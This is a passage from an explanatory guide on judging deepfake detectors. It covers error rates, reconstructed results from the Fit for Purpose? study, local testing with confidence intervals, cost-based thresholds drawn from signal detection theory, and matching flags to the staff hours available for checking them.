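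Before the classifiers ran, one investigator judged the same 150 images by eye, using only zoom, and got 94% right, while the best classifier got 79% right. When the investigator and a classifier disagreed, the investigator was right in 83% to 89% of cases. When they agreed, they were right 97% of the time, though 60% of the images in the set were fake. These results come from one trained person looking mainly at faces, and most low-resource offices have nobody with that training. In the conference version of the study, Rettinger and colleagues conclude that tools like these classifiers are useful for early triage and should not serve as standalone evidence.

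### Political fakes and a mislabelled error rate

The test set in *Fit for Purpose?* is closer to what an election office or political desk would receive. It contains 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents that had circulated on social media since 2018. Most are from the United States, and most of the images are 720p or lower. The authentic items include pictures and clips that people had wrongly called fake, so they are fairly representative of the disputed material such an office would check. The researchers counted simple edits, memes and cartoons as fakes alongside AI-made material, so some of the fakes that detectors missed may be Photoshop edits that an AI detector isn't designed to detect.

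For each tool, the researchers published accuracy and a "false acceptance rate" (FAR), but readers have to work out the false-positive rate themselves. The numbers make sense only if FAR is the share of fakes that a tool accepts as real, although in places the researchers discuss it as the share of real videos that a tool wrongly flags. One chatbot model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, had a FAR of zero, and the researchers conclude that it called every item fake. If FAR measured authentic items wrongly flagged, that model would have scored 100%.

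The same model's accuracy indicates the make-up of the test sets, because a program that calls everything fake is right exactly as often as the items are fake. It was right on 86.21% of images and 81.50% of videos, which fits 200 fakes among the 232 images and 141 among the 173 videos, leaving 32 authentic items in each set. The methods section instead reports 18 authentic images and 27 authentic videos, but with those counts the model would have scored 92.2% and 84.4%.

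Reality Defender had the highest image accuracy, 93.51%, which corresponds to 15 errors on 231 images (it seems to have left one unscored). Its FAR of 5.53% corresponds to 11 misses among 199 fakes. The other four errors must be authentic images that it flagged as fake, out of 32. The table gives the same calculation for other commercial tools, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Tool and material | Fakes cleared | Authentic items flagged | Interval for the false-positive rate |
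|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, images | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 | 4% to 29% |
| AI or Not, images | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 0.1% to 16% |
| Hive, images | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 0.1% to 16% |
| Deepfake Detector, images | 117 of 200 | 0 of 32 | 0% to 11% |
| AI or Not, videos | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 | 41% to 76% |
| Hive, videos | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 | 2% to 25% |

The researchers did not publish these counts, which are reconstructions. They change the results for at least one product, Hive. The 65.96% given earlier as its false-positive rate on real videos follows the paper's wording, but it is the share of fake videos that Hive cleared. Hive wrongly flagged about 9% of the real ones. AI or Not flagged one authentic image in 32 but more than half of the authentic videos, so its image results would have been a very poor guide for an office that receives video.

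A detector could also have high overall accuracy while failing on all authentic material. F3Net, an academic detector that analyses faces, was the most accurate of its group on images, at 89.36%. Its figures are consistent with a test on 173 fakes, of which it missed five, and 15 authentic images, all of which it flagged as fake.

General chatbots were not reliable detectors when the researchers tested them in September 2025. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 labeled 52 of the 141 fake videos real and two of the 32 real ones fake. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, and an office that wants to use a current chatbot as a detector would need to test it like any other tool.

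### Thresholds fixed on someone else's data

Research on fake speech usually reports a single figure, the equal error rate, which is the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold where the two are equal. Finding that threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake. A detector in use runs at whatever threshold its developer set, and its two error rates can be far apart.

Layton and colleagues showed in 2024 that speech detectors with similar equal error rates can perform very differently at the threshold in use. Two of the detectors they retrained had equal error rates of 25.5% and 22.9%. At the threshold in use, the first caught 44.2% of fakes and wrongly flagged 8.8% of authentic recordings, while the second caught 94.7% and wrongly flagged 41.7%. In the complaints office, the first would raise about 95 flags a month and the second about 430. A buyer comparing only the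 equal error rates could not tell that the second needs more than four times as much staff time.

Researchers ran detectors on nearly 150,000 recordings of real speech with no fakes among them. One detector, RawNet2, wrongly flagged 54% of these when nine in ten of its training examples were fake, and 0.09% when only a quarter were. Part of that improvement may come from overlap, because the real speech added to the training set came from the same audiobook collection, LibriSpeech, as some of the test speech. Even so, testing only on authentic files revealed a fault that did not show up on the standard test set.

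A detector that ranks files well can have the same trouble when its threshold is applied to new data. Chen and Xu set their lip-sync detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the authentic videos in their calibration set. On a different collection, which included fakes from generators that were new to it, the same threshold flagged 21% of authentic videos, and 35% once they were heavily compressed. A second version, tested on the seven-language collection, flagged between 35% and 78% of authentic videos, depending on the language. The detector still tended to score fakes higher than authentic videos, but the scores of authentic videos had risen, by about one and a half standard deviations in one collection, and many now exceeded the threshold.

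Chen and Xu corrected the threshold using only a handful of clips from the new source that were known to be authentic. They computed the mean and standard deviation of those clips' scores and put the threshold the same number of standard deviations above the new mean as it had been above the old one. With 20 clips, the false-positive rate fell to 3.5% or less in every setting they tried. With 10 clips it was as high as 7% in some draws, and with 50 it was at most 2.8%.

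Resetting the threshold also makes the detector miss more fakes. At the old threshold it caught 84% of the fakes from one generator, Diff2Lip, and at a threshold that flagged 1% of authentic videos it caught 22%. If the complaints office received 20 such fakes among 1,000 videos, the old threshold would flag 17 of the fakes and about 204 authentic videos, and the new one would flag about 4 fakes and 10 authentic videos. The share of correct flags would rise from 8% to 31%, but the detector would miss 16 fakes instead of 3. For a second generator, IP-LAP, it caught none of the fakes at the stricter threshold when the clips were heavily compressed.

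An office can copy this method only if its tool returns a score, such as a percentage next to the label, so that staff can ignore the label and apply their own threshold. If the tool returns only "real" or "fake", staff have to use the vendor's threshold.

### Checking for a watermark

A watermark checker ought to avoid some of these problems, because it looks for a signal deliberately embedded during generation. Google opened a standalone version of its SynthID checker to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). It covers images, video and audio from Google and its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026).

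Google's SynthID watermark has settled at least one prominent case. In the summer of 2026, a picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely while he was out of public view. eWeek reports in *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) that the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark in the picture. The watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

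The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent answers when it asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that the image carried markers of Google's AI tools, but in the reporters' third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the image.

In July a fact-checker found a fault that produces this kind of contradiction. In *Warning*, an analysis for the site Lead Stories, Schenk describes uploading an AI-made picture and a real photograph to the same Gemini chat, then doing the same with two videos. He varied the order across four chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second, so it either called a real file AI-made or missed a synthetic one, depending on the order. Schenk suspected the link between the chatbot and the watermark detector, and advised starting a new chat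 for every file. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests supported this. It is unknown whether the same fault misled The Intercept in January.

The false positives that Full Fact reported two weeks after the public launch are less certain. The evidence is mainly the word of the people who posted the images, who may not know that a colleague or a phone's editing feature used AI on a picture. Google's decision to update the tool suggests at least some of the labels were mistaken. An office should treat a positive watermark result as strong evidence with an unknown error rate.

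A negative result is much less informative. Some companies do not use SynthID, and the checker may not read the mark from every company that does. In July, for example, Gemini recognised only Google's own watermarks, and an image from ChatGPT had to go through OpenAI's separate checker. Someone may also have removed the mark deliberately.

A missing watermark only slightly lowers the probability that a file is fake if few deepfakes carry one. Suppose the checker can read a watermark in a fifth of the deepfakes that reach the complaints office. It finds four of the month's 20 deepfakes. The other 16 are among about 996 files with no watermark, so the probability that one of those files is fake is 1.6%, down from 2% before the check. If the checker also wrongly reports a watermark in one authentic file in a thousand, it will raise about one false alarm a month, and about one in five of its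 positive results will be wrong.

### A local test

An institution can measure its false-positive rate without a laboratory, although a court or forensic service would want more formal validation than this.

1. **Collect authentic items of the kinds that arrive.** The office needs to know that each item is genuine without asking a detector. Good sources are recordings that staff made themselves, originals from people the office can call, and footage of public meetings. Old archive material is useful because nobody could have cloned a voice convincingly in 2010, but the files should not make up the whole set, since phones and formats have changed. Pictures from public research collections are a poor choice because the detector may have trained on them.

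2. **Send each item along its normal route.** If the public submits clips through WhatsApp, staff should send the test clips through WhatsApp, download them and test the downloads. If people usually send a screen recording of a video, or hold one phone up to another, the test files need the same treatment.

3. **Run the detector as staff will use it.** That means the same subscription, settings and threshold. Staff should write down the date, the software version if the vendor gives one, and the score as well as the verdict. They should count refusals and inconclusive results separately. Incode, one of the tools in *Fit for Purpose?*, rejected images in which it found no sufficiently large face, and an office that dropped such refusals from its notes would not learn how much of its material the tool cannot handle.

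4. **Count the flags and compute an interval.** The interval shows how far chance could have moved the false-positive rate.

If the detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n authentic items is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a rate of 5% and 60 items, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. It is even smaller at higher rates, so if the detector flags none of the 60 items, the office can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 5%. The shortcut from the base-rate audit, three divided by the sample size, gives nearly the same limit. By that shortcut, a limit of 1% takes about 300 items with no flags.

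If the detector flagged x of n items and x is at least 1, a spreadsheet can calculate the interval. The formula BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1) returns the lower limit, and BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x) returns the upper limit. The table shows what an institution gains from different amounts of work.

| Authentic items tested | Upper limit if the detector flags none | Interval if it flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
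| 20 | 14% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1.0% to 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.8% to 8.1% |

The complaints office's rate of 5% could have come from a test in which the detector flagged 15 of 300 authentic recordings. The interval of 2.8% to 8.1% around that rate means that the share of flags that are correct, calculated earlier as 27%, could be anywhere from about 18% to 40%. If the office had tested only 60 recordings and the detector had flagged three, the range would be 12% to 64%. Even this smaller test would be enough to rule out publishing an accusation based on a flag alone.

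The formulas assume that the items are independent. Sixty clips from one interview share a speaker, a microphone and a room, and if something about that microphone triggers the detector, it may flag all of them. It is much better to test the detector on sixty clips that each come from a different caller.

A pooled rate can also hide a high error rate for a minority. Suppose 240 of the 300 recordings are in the area's main language and 60 are in another. If the detector flags two of the first group and 13 of the second, the total is still 15 of 300, or 5%. But the rates for the two groups are 0.8% and 22%, so people who speak the second language would have their genuine recordings flagged far more often. An office that serves two language communities needs about 60 items from each to detect a gap of that size reliably. If it receives both phone calls and video, it also needs about 60 of each.

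Measuring the true-positive rate is harder because it requires known fakes. The office can use confirmed fakes from its own past cases and from fact-checkers, and staff can make more with current generators, using their own voices and faces. They should send all of these through the normal route too. If the detector catches 45 of 50, the estimated rate is 90%, with an interval of 78% to 97%. That estimate applies only to the generators tested, so staff should record the result for each generator separately. The HeyGen result, zero catches in ten, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, which would still be poor.

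An office that plans to screen a large inbox and has time for only one test should run the detector on authentic recordings, because when fakes are rare the true-positive rate hardly affects how likely a flagged recording is to be fake. A newsroom that examines disputed clips, perhaps half of them fake, also needs to test the detector on fakes, because it depends much more on what it means when the detector doesn't flag a clip.

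A detector's free plan may allow only a few checks a day. Uploading a complainant's recording to an outside company may breach data-protection rules, so the test set should contain only material the office has permission to share. The company may also keep the uploads and train on them, which would inflate the detector's score on the next test. The office can guard against this by holding back part of the collection for later tests.

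### When to repeat the test

Vendors change their products without much notice. For that reason, *Fit for Purpose?* ran all its commercial tests within a few weeks of September 2025, and Rettinger and colleagues advise treating any result as an assessment made on a particular date. Google updated its SynthID checker in October 2026, so earlier tests of it measured a version that is no longer available.

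An office should repeat the full test when the vendor announces a new model, when the office changes its threshold or subscription, and when a new kind of material starts to arrive, such as recordings in another language or from a different messaging app. It also makes sense to run the test a few weeks before an election or any other period when staff will have no time to investigate odd results. The test with fakes needs repeating more often than the test with genuine material, because a popular new generator can lower the detection rate even if the software hasn't changed.

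Between full tests, the complaints office could catch a sudden failure by running the same 20 authentic recordings through the detector every month. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector would flag four or more of them less than 2% of the time. If an update had pushed the rate to 30%, it would do so about 89% of the time. Four or more flags would therefore be a good reason to stop using the detector's results until staff had repeated the full test. A sample this small would usually miss a rise from 5% to 10%, so a year of uneventful monthly checks does not replace the full test.

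## Setting the threshold by what each error costs

The error rates an office measures apply to one threshold, which staff can change if their tool returns a score. Changing it to reduce false positives increases misses, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Signal detection theory offers a way to choose that setting. Engineers developed the theory for electronic signals such as radar, and psychologists later applied it to perception and diagnosis.

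### Discrimination and criterion

Suppose the complaints office graphed the scores of its authentic recordings and its deepfakes separately. Each graph would form a hump, with the deepfakes' hump further to the right. The humps would overlap because some authentic recordings contain odd noises and some deepfakes are very good.

Doctors have the same problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a simplified example in which pressures between 10 and 40 occur in both healthy and diseased eyes. A doctor who diagnosed everyone above 10 would find nearly every case but alarm many healthy people. Raising the cutoff to 35 would alarm very few healthy people but miss more than half of the cases.

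In signal detection theory, the distance between the centres of the two humps, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It expresses how well the tool discriminates, and the user cannot change it. The criterion is the cut-off that the user picks, which for a detector is the threshold. Textbooks such as *Detection theory*, by Macmillan and Creelman (1991), explain how to measure the two separately. If both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, one pair of rates is enough to calculate d′:

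d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, which the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates. For the complaints office's rates of 90% and 5%, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.93.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the point where the tool flags nothing to the point where it flags everything, and it bows closer to perfect detection as d′ grows. The AUC that researchers quote for detectors is the area under this curve. The detector in the worked example has a d′ of 2.93, which gives a very good AUC of 98%. The best academic image detector in *Fit for Purpose?* reached 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.94 on the same assumptions.

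A detector can separate real videos from fakes fairly well and still misclassify many of them because its threshold is badly set. Of the three commercial tools that *Fit for Purpose?* tested on political videos, Hive had the highest AUC, 78%, and the lowest accuracy, 45%. AI or Not had an AUC of 59% and an accuracy of 75%. Hive's threshold was so high that it labeled two-thirds of the fakes as real, and four-fifths of the videos were fake. A lower threshold would have raised its accuracy with no other change to the software.

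### The threshold that costs least

If the office flags a recording, the expected cost is the probability that the recording is authentic, given its detector score, times the cost of a false positive. If the office clears it, the expected cost is the probability that it is fake, given the same score, times the cost of a miss. Flagging therefore has the lower expected cost when the odds that the recording is fake are greater than the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a miss.

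Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio for that score. With a base rate of p, the rule becomes:

flag if likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × cost of a false positive / cost of a miss

The likelihood ratio here applies to one exact score, while the figure of 18 used so far is an average over every score above the threshold. A recording that barely exceeds the complaints office's threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. With prior odds of 1 to 49, it has about a 3% probability of being fake, although 27% of all the office's flags are correct. Staff who can see the scores should not treat all flags as equally strong.

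In the rule, the cost of an error is the difference between the cost of getting a case wrong and the cost of getting it right. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) illustrate this in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* with published costs for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, but a correctly diagnosed one still cost $4,361, so the miss added only $1,798. Similarly, an election office may gain little from detecting a fake after most voters have seen it. In that case the cost of a miss is small, however much damage the fake did.

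For normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio reaches a required value β at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the average authentic score. If the complaints office decides that a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the required likelihood ratio is 49 × 1/10, or 4.9, and the best threshold is 1.46 + 0.54, or about 2.01, standard deviations above that average. About 2.2% of authentic recordings and 82% of deepfakes score above this threshold. The table gives the same calculation for other weightings of the two errors.

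| Relative cost of the errors | Likelihood ratio needed | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Flags a month | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 29 false positives | 1.7 | 5% | 90% | 67 | 27% |
| A miss costs 10 false positives | 4.9 | 2.2% | 82% | 38 | 43% |
| A miss and a false positive cost the same | 49 | 0.26% | 55% | 14 | 81% |
| A false positive costs 5 misses | 245 | 0.04% | 34% | 7 | 94% |

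The top row is the office's current threshold, which would be best only if a miss were about 29 times as bad as a false positive. Raising the threshold until 2.2% of authentic recordings exceed it would prevent about 27 false positives a month and let one or two more fakes through. That would be an improvement if a miss is as bad as ten false positives.

The office can set such a threshold using the authentic recordings from its own test. With 300 of them, it would set the threshold just below the seventh-highest score, so that the tool flags seven, or 2.3%. The true false-positive rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The threshold in the bottom row is much harder to apply. Its false-positive rate of 0.04% depends on the shape of the extreme end of the curve, where real scores may not be normally distributed, and the office would need to see no flags in about 7,500 authentic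 recordings to confirm it.

The best threshold also changes with the base rate. If deepfakes rose from 2% to 10% of recordings in the last weeks of a campaign, and a miss still cost ten times as much as a false positive, the required likelihood ratio would fall from 4.9 to 0.9. At the best threshold, the detector would then catch 93% of deepfakes and wrongly flag 7.7% of genuine recordings. Kaivanto and Steel give a similar example for tuberculosis, using a hypothetical test with a d′ of 1 and assuming that a miss costs 400 times as much as a false positive everywhere. At the low prevalence they assume for the United States, the best threshold catches 14% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. For Lusaka province in Zambia, where the disease was about 17 times as common, it catches 96% and wrongly flags 78%.

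Suppliers often ignore both base rates and the consequences of errors. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) reports that manufacturers chose the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, where a false positive wasted a pint of blood. They kept those thresholds when clinics began testing people, for whom a false positive meant alarm and further tests. The same thresholds were also used for groups with infection rates from 0.03% to 45%. Even if each error did the same harm in every group, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive result should have ranged from about 3,000 in the group with the lowest rate to about 1 in the group with the highest. A small newsroom has much the same problem if it uses a detector with the threshold its vendor chose for banks.

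### Comparing the detector with having none

An office that cannot change the vendor's threshold has to decide whether using the detector is better than treating every recording as authentic. At the complaints office, the detector prevents 18 misses a month and causes 49 false positives, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than about 2.7 times (49/18) as bad as a false positive.

If the two errors were equally bad, the office would be better off without the tool, since it would make 20 errors a month instead of 51. Using the tool at the table's threshold for equally bad errors, it would make about 12.

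Using the detector is as good as trusting everything when the harm of a false positive, divided by the harm of a miss, equals the odds that a flagged item is fake. At a base rate of 0.1%, those odds are 18 to 999, so the detector is better only if a miss is more than 55 times as bad as a false positive. At 50%, the odds are 18 to 1, so the detector is better even if a false positive is 17 times as bad as a miss.

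When half the files are fake, trusting all of them is not sensible, but a newsroom could treat every disputed clip as unproven. Publishing the clips that the detector clears improves on that policy only if rejecting a genuine clip is more than about 0.105 times as bad as publishing a fake, because the detector clears 10 fakes for every 95 genuine clips. An editor who thinks that publishing a fake is 20 times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip should therefore not rely on this detector's clearance to publish a disputed clip.

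Medical researchers do the same calculation under the name of net benefit, which Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) explain in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*:

net benefit = true positives / N − false positives / N × exchange rate

N is the number of people tested, and the exchange rate is the harm of a false positive as a fraction of the harm of a miss. To set this rate, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies they would be willing to do to find one serious cancer. If the answer is ten, the doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and the exchange rate is 1/9.

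In their example, 25 of 100 men have a serious prostate cancer, and a blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men. Biopsying only the men with a positive marker has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. At that exchange rate of nine unnecessary biopsies to one cancer found, the doctor would do better to biopsy everyone, even though the marker finds 88% of the cancers.

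The complaints office could ask its staff how many recordings they would investigate to find one deepfake. If they also answered ten, the detector's net benefit would be 18 − 49/9, or 12.6 per 1,000 recordings, as good as catching 12.6 fakes with no false positives. The net benefit would be zero at the break-even exchange rate of 18/49.

Running a detector has drawbacks even when the verdict is right, because the office pays a subscription and may have to send private recordings to an outside company. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many perfect tests someone would be willing to run to find one case. If the staff would check up to 200 recordings with a perfect detector to find one fake, each check counts as 1/200 of a miss. A thousand checks would then reduce the net benefit by 5, to 7.6. If the staff would check only 50, even a perfect detector would have zero net benefit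 at a 2% base rate.

A well-chosen threshold cannot make up for a detector that is poor at telling fakes from authentic recordings. Suppose the office's detector had a d′ of 0.94, like the best academic image detector in *Fit for Purpose?*, and a miss cost as much as ten false positives. At its best threshold, it would catch about two of the month's 20 fakes and wrongly flag about 15 authentic recordings. The month's errors would cost as much as about 193 false positives, compared with 200 with no detector. The detector in the worked example would reduce that total to about 58 at its best threshold.

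### An inconclusive band

With a single threshold, two recordings with almost the same score can get opposite verdicts. An office can avoid this by using two thresholds, flagging recordings above the upper one, clearing those below the lower one, and calling the rest inconclusive. Engineers call this a reject option. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for it in research on machines that read printed characters.

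Swets and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in law school admissions. Applicants whose predicted grades are above one cut-off normally get a place, those below a lower one normally don't, and a committee reads the files in between. The further apart the cut-offs are, the more files the committee has to read.

The rule follows from comparing three costs. Let q be the probability that a recording is fake, given its score and the base rate. Flagging it costs (1 − q) times the cost of a false positive, and clearing it costs q times the cost of a miss. Suppose an inconclusive result costs r whatever the truth is. The cheapest choice is then to:

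- clear the recording if q is below r / cost of a miss;
- flag it if q is above 1 − r / cost of a false positive;
- call it inconclusive otherwise.

Suppose the complaints office publicly rejects a complaint as a forgery when it flags the recording. It sets the cost of a false positive at 50 units, a miss at 10 and an inconclusive result at 1, which is roughly the trouble of phoning the people involved. The office should then clear recordings with less than a 10% chance of being fake and flag those with more than a 98% chance. In an average month, it would flag about two recordings, nearly always correctly, and call 34 inconclusive, of which 14 would be fakes. It would clear the other 964, including about four fakes.

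The errors and inconclusive results together would cost about 73 units, compared with 153 for the best single threshold and 200 for no detector. The 34 inconclusive recordings account for almost half of the 73. Someone has to examine each of them another way, and a small staff may not have the time. The upper threshold is also too extreme for the office to check with a test set of ordinary size. In practice, the office would probably flag nothing on the score alone and use the detector only to choose which recordings to investigate.

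The saving also depends on an inconclusive result doing little harm. With these error costs, the inconclusive band is worth having only if r is below about 8.3 units. Suppose people treat "inconclusive" as half an accusation, so that it does half the harm of a false positive to an honest complainant and half the harm of a miss when the recording is fake. Its expected harm is then always halfway between that of flagging and that of clearing, so one of those two is always at least as good.

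If a judge disregards a tenant's genuine voicemail because a detector's result was inconclusive, the tenant loses her evidence just as she would if the detector had flagged it as fake. An inconclusive result helps her only if the court then looks at something else, such as the phone company's records. Forensic scientists have a separate dispute about how to count inconclusive results when testing a method.

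Jia and colleagues conclude that, for a detector in real use, calibration and the ability to withhold a verdict matter more than the highest score on a clean test. Even if the vendor doesn't offer an "inconclusive" band, an office can add one to any tool that returns a score. It should make sure people outside the office know what "inconclusive" means.

### Estimating costs that fall on other people

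The threshold rule uses the two error costs only as a ratio, which depends on what the office does after a flag. If a flag leads to a phone call to the sender, a false positive takes a few minutes and causes some irritation, and a miss might reasonably be ten times as bad. If a flag leads to a public accusation, a false positive means calling an honest person a forger, which might be five times as bad as a miss. The same office can use a threshold with a false positive rate near 2.2% for phone calls and require far stronger evidence for accusations.

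An institution that counts only its own losses can end up using a detector that does more harm than good. Suppose a lender uses the detector from the worked case to check 1,000 recorded calls a month, one of which uses a cloned voice. Each missed fraud costs the lender $8,000, so catching 90% of frauds saves an average of $7,200 a month. The detector also stops about 50 genuine callers, each of whom costs the lender $40 in staff time and lost business. That comes to $2,000, which leaves the lender $5,200 a month better off. But if each delayed loan also costs the customer $400, those 50 people lose $20,000 between them, far more than the lender gains.

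Legal costs are relatively easy to express in money by multiplying the chance of a claim by its likely size. They leave out the harm that errors do to people who don't sue.

Reputational costs are harder to estimate because the two errors are not equally visible. A newsroom that broadcasts a deepfake will soon hear about it, but a photographer whose genuine picture an editor rejects may never learn why. If editors estimate costs from the complaints they receive, they will underestimate the cost of a false positive.

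A professional's own interests can enter such an estimate, as they did in the 1/400 ratio for tuberculosis. Kaivanto and Steel report that Lusted, who calculated the ratio in 1971, asked physicians what a correct diagnosis was worth to the patient and to society, and also to their own self-esteem and their reputation with other doctors. An office that lists these values separately can check whether its threshold would change if it left out its own embarrassment.

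The office doesn't need one exact ratio. Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who would accept about ten biopsies per cancer found, knows colleagues who would go a little higher, and considers any risk threshold under 5% or over 20% unreasonable. Vickers and colleagues then compare the options across that range with a decision curve, a graph that Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006).

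The complaints office could ask its staff, some past complainants and a candidate's representative how many wrongly flagged authentic recordings they would accept to stop one fake. If all the answers were between 5 and 30, the detector would be worth using at the vendor's threshold, because every answer would be above the break-even figure of 2.7. If they ranged from 1 to 30, the office would have to settle the disagreement before buying the tool, or use a stricter threshold.

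### Whether the costs are comparable

Many people would object to weighing these errors against each other, because a voter misled by a fake and a complainant whom an office wrongly calls a forger suffer different kinds of harm, and there is no common unit for them. Swets and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They ask how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one patient who becomes violent, and note that no court has ever answered with a number. *Fit for Purpose?* makes the similar point that nobody has established what balance of detector errors is acceptable for social media moderation, forensic work or journalism.

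Swets and colleagues reply that any threshold implies some weighing of costs and benefits, whether or not anyone has stated it. An office can work out from its threshold how much worse it is treating one error than the other. In the worked case, the vendor's setting makes sense at a 2% base rate only if a miss is 29 times as bad as a false positive. If half the recordings were fake, the same setting would make sense only if a false positive were 1.7 times as bad as a miss, and the vendor cannot have intended both ratios.

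Kaivanto and Steel point out that people may choose a threshold out of habit or convenience, so the values it implies are those that would justify the choice, not necessarily those anyone holds. An editor who keeps the default setting hasn't decided that a miss is 29 times as bad as a false alarm. But the editor's office will make the same errors as one that had decided so, with the same harm to the people it wrongly flags.

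Some people will still believe that an institution must not wrong an honest person just to catch more fakes. They could limit the false-positive rate and accept whatever detection rate results, a method Swets and colleagues also describe. With a limit of 1%, the detector in the worked example would catch 73% of the deepfakes. A limit is easier to explain to the public than a cost ratio, but someone still has to choose it. At a 2% base rate, the 1% limit implies that a miss is about four times as bad as a false positive.

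If nobody sets a threshold, staff will each apply their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracked ones. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, the false-positive rate ranged from zero to nearly 100%, as Swets and colleagues recount. Some of that spread came from differences in skill between bases, but much of it came from technicians setting different thresholds. The same thing can happen in an office where one person acts on a score of 60% and another waits for 90%. If the office writes down its threshold and the cost ratio behind it, a complainant whose genuine recording it flagged can argue that the ratio is wrong.

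## Matching flags to the staff who must check them

At the complaints office, only 27% of flags are correct, so someone has to check each one before the office acts on it. Suppose a check takes three hours, in which an examiner phones the sender, asks for the original file and looks for other recordings of the same event. Checking the 67 flags in an average month then takes 201 hours. If the staff can spare 120 hours a month, about three-quarters of a full-time post, they can check 40 flags, and the backlog grows by 27 a month. After six months the backlog is 162 flags, or about four months of work.

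### Hours and accuracy

The table shows how many deepfakes the staff find in their 120 hours, assuming that every check reaches the right answer.

| Threshold and order of checking | Flags a month | Hours needed | Deepfakes found in 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's threshold, in order of arrival | 67 | 201 | 11 |
| The same, if the detector caught every deepfake | 69 | 207 | 12 |
| Vendor's threshold, highest scores first | 67 | 201 | 17 |
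| Stricter threshold, in any order | 38 | 115 | 16 |

If the detector caught every deepfake, the staff would find only one more a month, while 81 more hours of staff time would help them find seven more. With the stricter threshold, which suits an office that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false positive, the detector catches fewer deepfakes, but the staff find more because they no longer spend hours on the weakest flags. Checking the highest scores first works about as well, but it leaves 27 flags unchecked every month, and the office needs a rule for closing them.

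The checks needed at the stricter threshold only just fit the available hours. The number of flags varies by chance and will exceed 40 in about one month in three. If flags arrive at random and every check takes exactly three hours, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of around 30 staff hours, or about a week at this office. With 30 flags a month, the wait would be under five staff hours. An office that plans to use all its hours will therefore finish many checks late.

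Faster checks would also help. To check all 67 flags in 120 hours, staff would have to average about an hour and 47 minutes per flag. An office can find out how long its own checks take by timing the first 20, ideally before it signs a contract.

### Delay before a vote or a hearing

A deepfake that staff expose the day after an election has done the same harm as one the detector missed. If they hold back an authentic recording until after the vote, voters lose the information, as they would with a false positive. As anlen points out, even unconvincing synthetic media can do damage if it spreads before anyone has verified it.

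Detectors also tend to raise the most flags when staff have the least time. Suppose 500 recordings arrive in the last two weeks of a campaign and 10% of them are deepfakes. At the vendor's threshold, the detector raises about 68 flags, as many as in a normal month, and the staff have about 60 hours to do 200 hours of work. The cost rule recommends a lower threshold for a 10% base rate, which would raise about 81 flags, but the rule doesn't account for the hours that each flag takes from other checks.

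Meanwhile, the office must decide what to do with the flagged recordings nobody has checked. If it holds back the 27 left over in an ordinary month, it blocks about 20 authentic recordings, but if it lets them through, about seven deepfakes pass.

Staff can come to treat an unchecked flag as a finding, even if nobody intends it. A complaint marked "flagged, awaiting review" looks suspicious to each colleague who opens the file, and after two months few of them will remember that most flags are wrong. Staff trying to reduce the backlog may start closing cases based only on the detector's score. In court, if nobody has checked the flag on a voicemail that a tenant submitted as evidence of threats, the judge can postpone the hearing, which leaves the tenant living with the threats, or go ahead with the flag in the file. An office can limit the damage by deciding in advance that unchecked flags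 expire after a set number of days and that the file then records no finding.

### How well people detect deepfakes

The table assumed that every check is right, but staff who only watched or listened would often be wrong. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, gives an average accuracy of 55.5% (interval 49% to 62%). People were right about 62% of the time on audio, 57% on video and 53% on images. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found an accuracy of 56.1%, slightly but reliably better than chance. Participants were right more often about real faces than about fake ones.

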